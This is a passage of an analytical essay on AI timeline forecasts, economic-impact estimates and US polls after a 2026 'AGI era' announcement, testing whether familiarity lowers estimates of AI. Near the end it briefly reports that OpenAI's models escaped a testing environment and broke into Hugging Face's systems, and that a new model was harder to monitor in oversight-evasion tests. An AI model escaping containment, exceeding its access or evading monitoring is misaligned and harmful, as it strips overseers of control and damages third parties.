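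*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, reports dates that had moved earlier again, but only slightly. The case for the forecast had still improved, because the project had by then broadened the evidence in its model, which originally relied on METR's time horizons. Its forecasters also felt somewhat more confident.

People who only read news reports may have misunderstood these changes. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that articles about their new model contained substantial errors. A scenario's date isn't a median forecast, so a reader who compares the 2027 in the scenario's title with Kokotajlo's later forecast of late 2029 could wrongly conclude that he had pushed AGI back by more than two years.

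### Why a date can slip by itself

The Metaculus crowd moved the other way. Over about seven months, its predicted date for weakly general AI slipped by ten months, so the expected wait grew from 22 months to 25. This seems to match what the habituation view predicts, since its forecasters had presumably been using steadily better AI throughout.

However, some slippage is normal while an event hasn't happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 13.5 years, so the forecaster's median date is 13.5 years away. If AGI hasn't arrived a year later and the forecaster still thinks the chance is 5% a year, the median is again 13.5 years away, and the date has moved back by a year. At that rate, the passage of time accounts for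 seven months of the delay in Metaculus's forecast, which leaves three months to explain.

The question's criteria may explain why forecasters moved the date back. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a form of the Turing test, reach set scores on a language puzzle and on the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam, and learn to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. AI companies have little commercial reason to build one system that does all of these things, or to prove that it can. Forecasters could therefore have chosen a later date because they doubted that anyone would run the test, without lowering their opinion of AI's abilities.

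This natural slippage makes the AI Impacts results more striking. Between 2016 and 2024, researchers moved their date for HLMI 19 years earlier, whereas if they had learned nothing new, they would have been expected to move it a few years later.

### A date of 2050, if AGI comes at all

LEAP's date of 2050 can be misread because its definition of AGI has several conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that surpassed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but not nearly all film editors wouldn't count.

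The panel's experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and the date of 2050 assumes that it does arrive by then. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer to 40%:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, they put the chance that it arrives by 2050 at 50%, and by 2065 at 75%. The overall chance reaches 50% when this conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is halfway between the two figures, or about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different panellists, but it shows that the experts were less confident than "AGI by 2050" suggests.

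The question also uses an unusual test, under which AGI exists once more than half of the panel agree that it does. A panellist who thinks experts will always find a reason to withhold the label should name a late date, even if they expect extremely capable AI much sooner. If people do keep raising the standard for AGI, forecasts of this kind will already reflect that, and the date will be later than when the panel actually expects the technology to arrive.

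LEAP has no earlier forecast of AGI to compare with this one, but participants in FRI's 2022 tournament answered a similar question. They gave the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about advanced AI, would affirm by certain dates that AGI existed. For 2050, superforecasters gave 20.5% and experts 45.5%. By the calculation above, LEAP's superforecasters gave about 40% by 2047, and its experts gave 40% by 2050. The superforecasters seem to have roughly doubled their estimate, while the experts hardly changed theirs. Only about 30 superforecasters and 15 experts answered the earlier question, and Bostrom might be easier or harder to persuade than a panel. Still, a larger change among superforecasters makes sense, since their forecasts of AI benchmarks had been much further off than the experts'.

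Researchers gave much earlier dates in a survey that defined AGI more loosely. The technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, a month after Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. It defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% in three to five. About two-thirds therefore thought AGI already existed or would by 2031. The sample is small, and Cybernews and LEAP surveyed different people, so the contrast with 2050 isn't evidence that experts moved their forecasts two decades earlier over the summer.

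Of the same researchers, 52.4% said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought that current methods were enough. Someone who expects a breakthrough soon and someone who thinks none is needed could forecast the same date for AGI, but they would revise it for different reasons. A year of steady improvement in existing models should bring the date closer for the person who thinks current methods are enough, but might not change it for the person who expects a breakthrough.

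### What would change forecasters' minds about speed

Forecasters sometimes say in advance which evidence would change their forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to compress six years of progress, equal to that from 2018 to 2024, into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. When the question assumed that AI systems could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters' estimates rose to 18%.

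Six years of progress in two years is a threefold speed-up. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were progressing at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with the upper end of the interval just under three. The two figures have different starting points, but forecasters who had given a threefold speed-up an 8% chance should raise that probability after seeing an estimate this high, unless they have a reason not to, such as doubts about the index METR used.

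### Forecasts of economic effects

Two early forecasts of AI's economic effects differed widely. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise global output by 7% over ten years and annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

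Acemoglu's figure comes from a short calculation. He took it that AI could affect about a fifth of the tasks in the economy, and that firms would find it worthwhile to automate about a quarter of those within ten years. That leaves about 4.6% of tasks, and AI would lower the cost of doing them by around 14.4% on average:

gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving
0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

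A bank and an academic made the two forecasts a year apart, using different methods and measuring different things. Neither had changed their mind, so the difference between the forecasts doesn't show that economists were becoming less optimistic about AI. Most of the disagreement was about how many tasks firms would hand over to AI and how much money that would save.

The formula also shows how someone could sharply raise their forecast of AI capabilities and still expect a modest economic effect. If better models led them to double both the share of tasks and the cost saving in Acemoglu's calculation, the gain would be four times as large but still only about 2.7% over a decade. An extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year would compound to about 16% over the same period. They would be especially likely to expect a modest effect if they shared Narayanan and Kapoor's view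 that firms will be slow to adopt AI.

LEAP has the clearest record of people revising a forecast of AI's impact, because FRI asked the same panel the same question in summer 2025 and spring 2026. The question was how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

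| Group | Average in summer 2025 | Average in spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Changes in the panel's membership don't explain these averages, because FRI compared the answers of panellists who took both surveys, including 264 experts and superforecasters. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% in the first survey to 53% in the second. The most common choice among superforecasters rose from level 7 to level 8.

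The averages don't show how many individual forecasts moved in opposite directions, however. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. The same news may have convinced some people that AI would be more important than they had thought and others that it would be less important, or people may have answered a vague question differently nine months later without having changed their minds.

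Like most of the panel's capability forecasts, its impact forecasts thus shifted towards expecting more from AI, sooner. But a rise of 0.2 levels doesn't correspond to any particular rate of economic growth. A panellist who expects AI to transform warfare or friendship might raise the score without changing their productivity forecast. Portfolio also notes that the median LEAP expert expects far less progress than the leaders of the top AI laboratories do.

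### Whether familiarity pushed the dates later

The forecasts mostly moved earlier as AI became familiar, which is a problem for a simple version of the habituation view. A more careful version says only that familiarity makes people's estimates lower than they would otherwise have been. In that case, the change in a forecast has several parts:

change in date = effect of new evidence + effect of familiarity + effect of different people and questions

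Researchers moved their date for HLMI five years closer between 2023 and 2024. New evidence might account for the whole change, or it might have justified a ten-year move that familiarity cut in half. The survey measures only the net change, so it is consistent with both explanations. Differences in survey method make the change harder to interpret, because AI Impacts changed where it found its respondents, and different organisations have never asked matching questions.

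Kokotajlo and Lifland's change of direction is more informative because the same two people made both revisions and had followed AI closely throughout. Familiarity builds up over time, so its effect should push forecasts in one direction or level off. It can't explain why they pushed their dates back in 2025 and then brought them forward a few months later. New evidence can explain both revisions, which tracked what AI systems were doing at the time. Familiarity may still have had a small, steady effect, but it was too weak to stop them from revising sharply when the evidence changed.

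These forecasters are a poor guide to everyone else, though, because they put dates on their predictions, look up the latest measurements before revising them, and expect strangers to check the results. Habituation would be most likely to affect people who use AI regularly but never look at measurements of it.

The LEAP survey's public group is somewhat closer to that description, and its forecast of AI's importance rose by only 0.07 levels, while the superforecasters' rose by 0.39. Habituation could explain this, if nine months of everyday use offset most of the effect of the news. But members of the public may also not have heard the news, or may have tried only the weaker free products. Since their estimate started lowest and hardly moved, they look more like people who never update than like disappointed enthusiasts. FRI recruited most of them from people who had taken an active part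 in its earlier studies, so the average American may have followed AI even less closely.

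## What the public believed when AGI was declared

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era, and within six weeks pollsters had asked thousands of Americans what they thought of AI. Most people never forecast a time horizon or look at a capability index, so these polls are the closest thing to a record of what they believed when a leading company began treating AGI as something that had already happened.

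### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman's claim was more tentative than the phrase in the headlines. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that he called the model a "generational leap" and thought people might eventually see it as the arrival of AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes another account of the briefing, in which Brockman described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing". When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. If so, the expert panel in OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft no longer had a claim to verify.

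OpenAI didn't formally claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term". Siegler agrees that it has become a marketing term, and thinks using it at a launch was a mistake because people would expect the world to change overnight, and it wouldn't.

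Business Standard reports that Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, but that ARC Prize denied its near-perfect score proved AGI, since the test's environments are closed and rule-bound in a way that the real world is not. Goldstuck proposed letting Astra give the press briefing as a less structured test. Reporters don't follow a script, and Astra would have had to recognise which of their questions it couldn't answer.

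Anyone who followed the news that week could have heard one OpenAI leader suggest that AGI had arrived and another call the term irrelevant. Indifference was a reasonable response, so we can't infer from it what people thought Astra could do. Few people had tried Astra, because OpenAI gave it first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days". People with free accounts were still judging AI by weaker systems.

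### The polls that followed

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers the first of four national polls. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others. But very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the US had to develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries.

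*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on the second, from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. The third is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Ipsos ran the fourth for ABC News and The Washington Post, and *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares it with four other surveys.

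| Poll | Interviews | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Harm, jobs, competition and benefits | More pessimism than optimism |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% little or not at all |
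| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

Respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll also chose among four options for what US companies should do. Slowing down was the choice of 47%, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. In addition, 86% supported independent safety standards, even if the standards delayed development.

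The CBS poll deserves somewhat less weight than the others. YouGov recruits its respondents from people who have signed up to take surveys, and Roser left out all polls of that kind because they can be badly biased. In his example, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

### What people had said before

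Quinnipiac asked the public one question both before and after the announcement, although the polls on either side of it were about six months apart. In spring 2025, spring 2026 and September 2026, it asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The first two results come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report with the same main title as September's.

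| Published | More harm | More good |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% |

Opinion became much more negative in the year before March 2026 and was about the same in September, when the two-point fall was smaller than the margin of error. On this question, people were not noticeably more or less alarmed after the launch of Astra than they had been in the spring, though opinion could have changed and then changed back in between.

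Surveys that go back further also show that most of the change came earlier. The Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, a ratio of almost six to one. Roser reports that the ratio was about two to one in 2021, when Pew first asked the question, in slightly different wording that referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs".

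YouGov found more change in opinion in a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September. The headline of its report, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), seems to conflict with Quinnipiac's finding of little change. Both could be right, because someone who already expected AI to do more harm than good can come to see the risks as more serious without changing their answer to Quinnipiac's question.

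In three polls from 2026, most people thought AI was moving too fast, and no more than 8% thought it was moving too slowly. The share who said too fast was 59% in a Fox News poll in January, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 71% in a poll by YouGov (2026) in May, and 64% in an AP-NORC poll in September. The changes between polls are less reliable than the majority found in all three, because the organisations recruit people differently and word their questions differently. The seven-point fall between May and September may therefore mean nothing, even though normalisation would predict a fall after the AGI announcement.

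The answer options make an even larger difference. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 9% of adults thought AI did more good than harm, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's poll. Gallup also let people say that AI did equal amounts of both, and 52% chose that. Without accounting for this option, someone comparing Gallup's May figure with Quinnipiac's September figure might conclude that enthusiasm had nearly quadrupled over the summer.

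### Concern isn't an estimate

These results count against the simple idea that people stop worrying about AI as they get used to it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% use AI every day. Over roughly the same period, the share expecting more harm than good from AI also rose.

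People who think they know AI well have stronger feelings about it. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. More of them were excited too, 44% compared with 12%. If familiarity dulled people's reactions, we'd expect both figures to be lower in the group that claimed to know more. However, people rated their own knowledge, and those with strong feelings about AI probably read more about it.

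People who have used AI tend to view it less negatively than people who only know about it. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 62% of those who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves. Using AI may have reassured some people, but people who expect harm are also less likely to try it.

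We can't infer from this how capable people think AI is, because people can also fear AI for performing badly. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 76% of respondents thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. According to Rutgers, 45% to 54% of Americans say AI shouldn't be used at all in decisions about things like hiring, loans and parole. Someone who expects an inaccurate program to keep the wrong person in prison has a low opinion of AI and good reason to be concerned about it, and might worry less if AI became more accurate.

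"Too fast" is just as ambiguous, because it can mean faster than a person would like or faster than they think governments can write rules. Two people who both think AI progress has stalled could disagree about whether it is too fast if one of them never wanted any progress.

Quinnipiac asked about *future* AI systems that could *potentially* threaten human survival, and 73% were concerned. Roser fairly takes them as believing that there is a risk, but that belief could be very weak. Someone who thinks today's chatbots are useless, and sees a 1% chance of such a threat in the next century, could sensibly answer "very concerned" because so much is at stake. The answer does rule out the view that AI will never become powerful, since a weak system couldn't threaten humanity.

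A poll also can't show how often people think about AI when nobody asks. In the weather study, Twitter users stopped mentioning unusual temperatures that still made them unhappy. A telephone interviewer, by contrast, raises the subject of human extinction with people who may not have thought about it for months. Many of the 73% could be sincerely concerned when asked but have other priorities the rest of the time.

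The most common complaints in these polls are that AI moves too fast, will take jobs and may hurt people. Few people would worry about imminent mass unemployment from AI if they found it underwhelming. Yet some AI executives have treated public dislike as a failure to see what AI can do. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in autumn 2025 that it "cracks me up when I hear people call AI underwhelming", a remark Futurism quotes in an article on company leaders who can't understand why the public dislikes their products. The public's low trust in AI's answers gives his view some support.

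### Faster than they expected

One question addresses underestimation more directly because it asks people to compare AI's progress with their earlier expectations. In March 2026, 51% told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast. If people are right about the pace, about half of Americans had, by their own account, underestimated the *rate* of progress, and fewer than one in ten had overestimated it.

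But these people noticed the change, so they resemble the straight-line forecaster, who keeps being surprised, more than someone who has got used to progress. Comparing the answers by generation is a rough way to check whether surprise fades with familiarity.

| Generation | Say they know a great deal or a good amount about AI | Say AI is moving faster than they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (born 1997–2008) | 64% | 54% |
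| Millennials (1981–1996) | 52% | 49% |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 47% | 50% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 29% | 54% |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 11% | 42% |

Gen Z adults were more than twice as likely as baby boomers to claim good knowledge of AI, and exactly as likely to say it was progressing faster than they had expected. The oldest group was the least surprised, partly because 14% of them didn't give an answer. Generations differ in many other ways, so another difference might have cancelled out an effect of familiarity. Some people may also have said "faster than expected" as a complaint. Still, the table shows no sign that those who know AI best are the least surprised by its progress.

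Another result from the same poll fits normalisation better. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had analysed data with it rose from 17% to 27%. But their answers about how much AI affected their day-to-day lives were largely unchanged: 21% said a lot, 29% some, 30% only a little and 17% not at all. This could be the pattern from the chatbot experiment, in which people used AI more than they said they wanted to. Or people may have noticed that they look things up in a new way and decided that this hadn't changed their lives much.

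### Polls about what AI can do

In 2023 and again in May 2026, Gallup asked Americans more directly whether AI did various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. The share answering "worse" fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice, but didn't change for making hiring recommendations. Most of the people who stopped answering "worse" seem to have moved to "about as well", since the share answering "better" hardly changed, except for help with homework, where it rose from 26% to 29%.

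Americans' estimates of AI therefore rose over three years as they became much more used to it. The rise was small for a period that began around the time of GPT-4, and Americans on the whole still rated AI below people, so their estimates may have fallen further below AI's actual abilities even as they rose. We can't tell from the survey, because its terms are too vague to check the answers against the facts. "AI" might mean a free chatbot or a hospital's specialist system, and "people" might mean doctors or neighbours. Driving should be the easiest to check, since crashes per mile can be counted, but a respondent could be thinking of a robotaxi or of the lane-keeping system in their own car.

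The same survey also shows most clearly that people's attitudes toward AI can change separately from their estimates of its abilities. In 2023, 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good. The figure fell to 31% in 2025 and returned to 39% in 2026. Using this question to infer what people thought of AI's abilities would suggest no change between 2023 and 2026, although their opinion had risen on several tasks. Among 18- to 29-year-olds, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47%. Gallup reports that familiarity with AI increased in every age group.

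A question about fakes comes closest to one that researchers could mark. In March, 56% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat confident that they could tell a real video or recording from one made by AI. In Epoch AI's test with still pictures, described at the start, participants identified images from recent models correctly 54% of the time. If they guessed whenever they couldn't tell, and half their guesses were right, then the share of pictures they could really tell, k, comes from

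0.54 = k + (1 − k)/2

which gives k = 0.08. They could tell for about one picture in twelve. With early Midjourney images, where accuracy was 71%, the same sum gives 42%.

The two results suggest that many Americans underestimate how convincing AI fakes have become. The evidence isn't conclusive, because different people took part, videos may be easier to spot than pictures, and "somewhat confident" could mean that a person expects to catch only the clumsy ones. Quinnipiac also found that 28% had shared a video and later learned that AI had made it, so some people have had reason to lose confidence. If the 56% do overestimate their ability to spot fakes, habituation could be the cause, since they may have learned to look for mistakes that newer models no longer make, but vanity would explain it just as well.

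People may also underestimate AI because of what they think intelligence requires. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about whether AI could have experiences such as sight or pain. The median member of the public put the chance that AI already had them at 5%. Most of the public thought AI would need such experiences to perform at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. A person who holds both beliefs should put the chance that AI can already write a complex book as well as a human author at 5% at most, however good the latest model is.

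The researchers were even more doubtful that AI had experiences, with a median of 1%, but most didn't think experiences were necessary for any of the tasks. They could therefore judge whether AI can write a good book by reading one it had written. The public's assumption resembles the AI effect that Tesler and Hofstadter described, and someone could hold it without ever having used a chatbot.

Pollsters rarely repeat questions about AI's abilities. Our World in Data notes that most surveys give only a snapshot, and that two recurring YouGov surveys are among the few that track American opinion over time. In one of them, YouGov asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. The answers can show whether people are coming to expect more from machines, but the question has no deadline, so there is no set date for checking them.

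To measure underestimation, a poll would have to name a task, a system and a date, as the forecasting questions for LEAP's public panel do for time horizons. It would also have to include tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do every task on the list, respondents can only err by underestimating it, so the poll could find underestimation even if the public overestimates AI on harder tasks. If AI could do only ten of 20 tasks, someone who said it could do all 20 would be wrong as often as someone who said it could do none.

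### Too much happened at once

Even good capability questions couldn't have isolated the effect of normalisation in September 2026, because so much else was happening. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fried reports that Astra was also the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI acknowledged it was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report for the Associated Press that leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

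These events should have raised both people's concern about AI and their estimates of what it can do, since a program that breaks into another company is clearly capable. Normalisation would have lowered both. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting more harm than good fell from 55% to 53%. This could have happened if, for example, the break-in raised the share by ten points and growing familiarity lowered it by 12, or if neither had any effect and the fall was due to chance.

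Politics influences the answers too. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered its risks very serious. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, and the midterm elections were weeks away. Democrats and Republicans can use the same chatbots, so differences in familiarity are unlikely to explain gaps of 22 and 24 points.

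Pollsters could isolate the effect of the announcement with an experiment. They could tell all respondents that OpenAI had released a new model, tell a random half that OpenAI's president had also declared the AGI era, and then ask everyone what the model can do. If the half who heard about the declaration rated the model as less capable, that would show that calling it AGI makes AI seem less impressive. The effect of using AI every day for years would be much harder to test, because pollsters can't randomly assign people a history of daily use, and by autumn 2026 about seven in ten Americans had already used AI.
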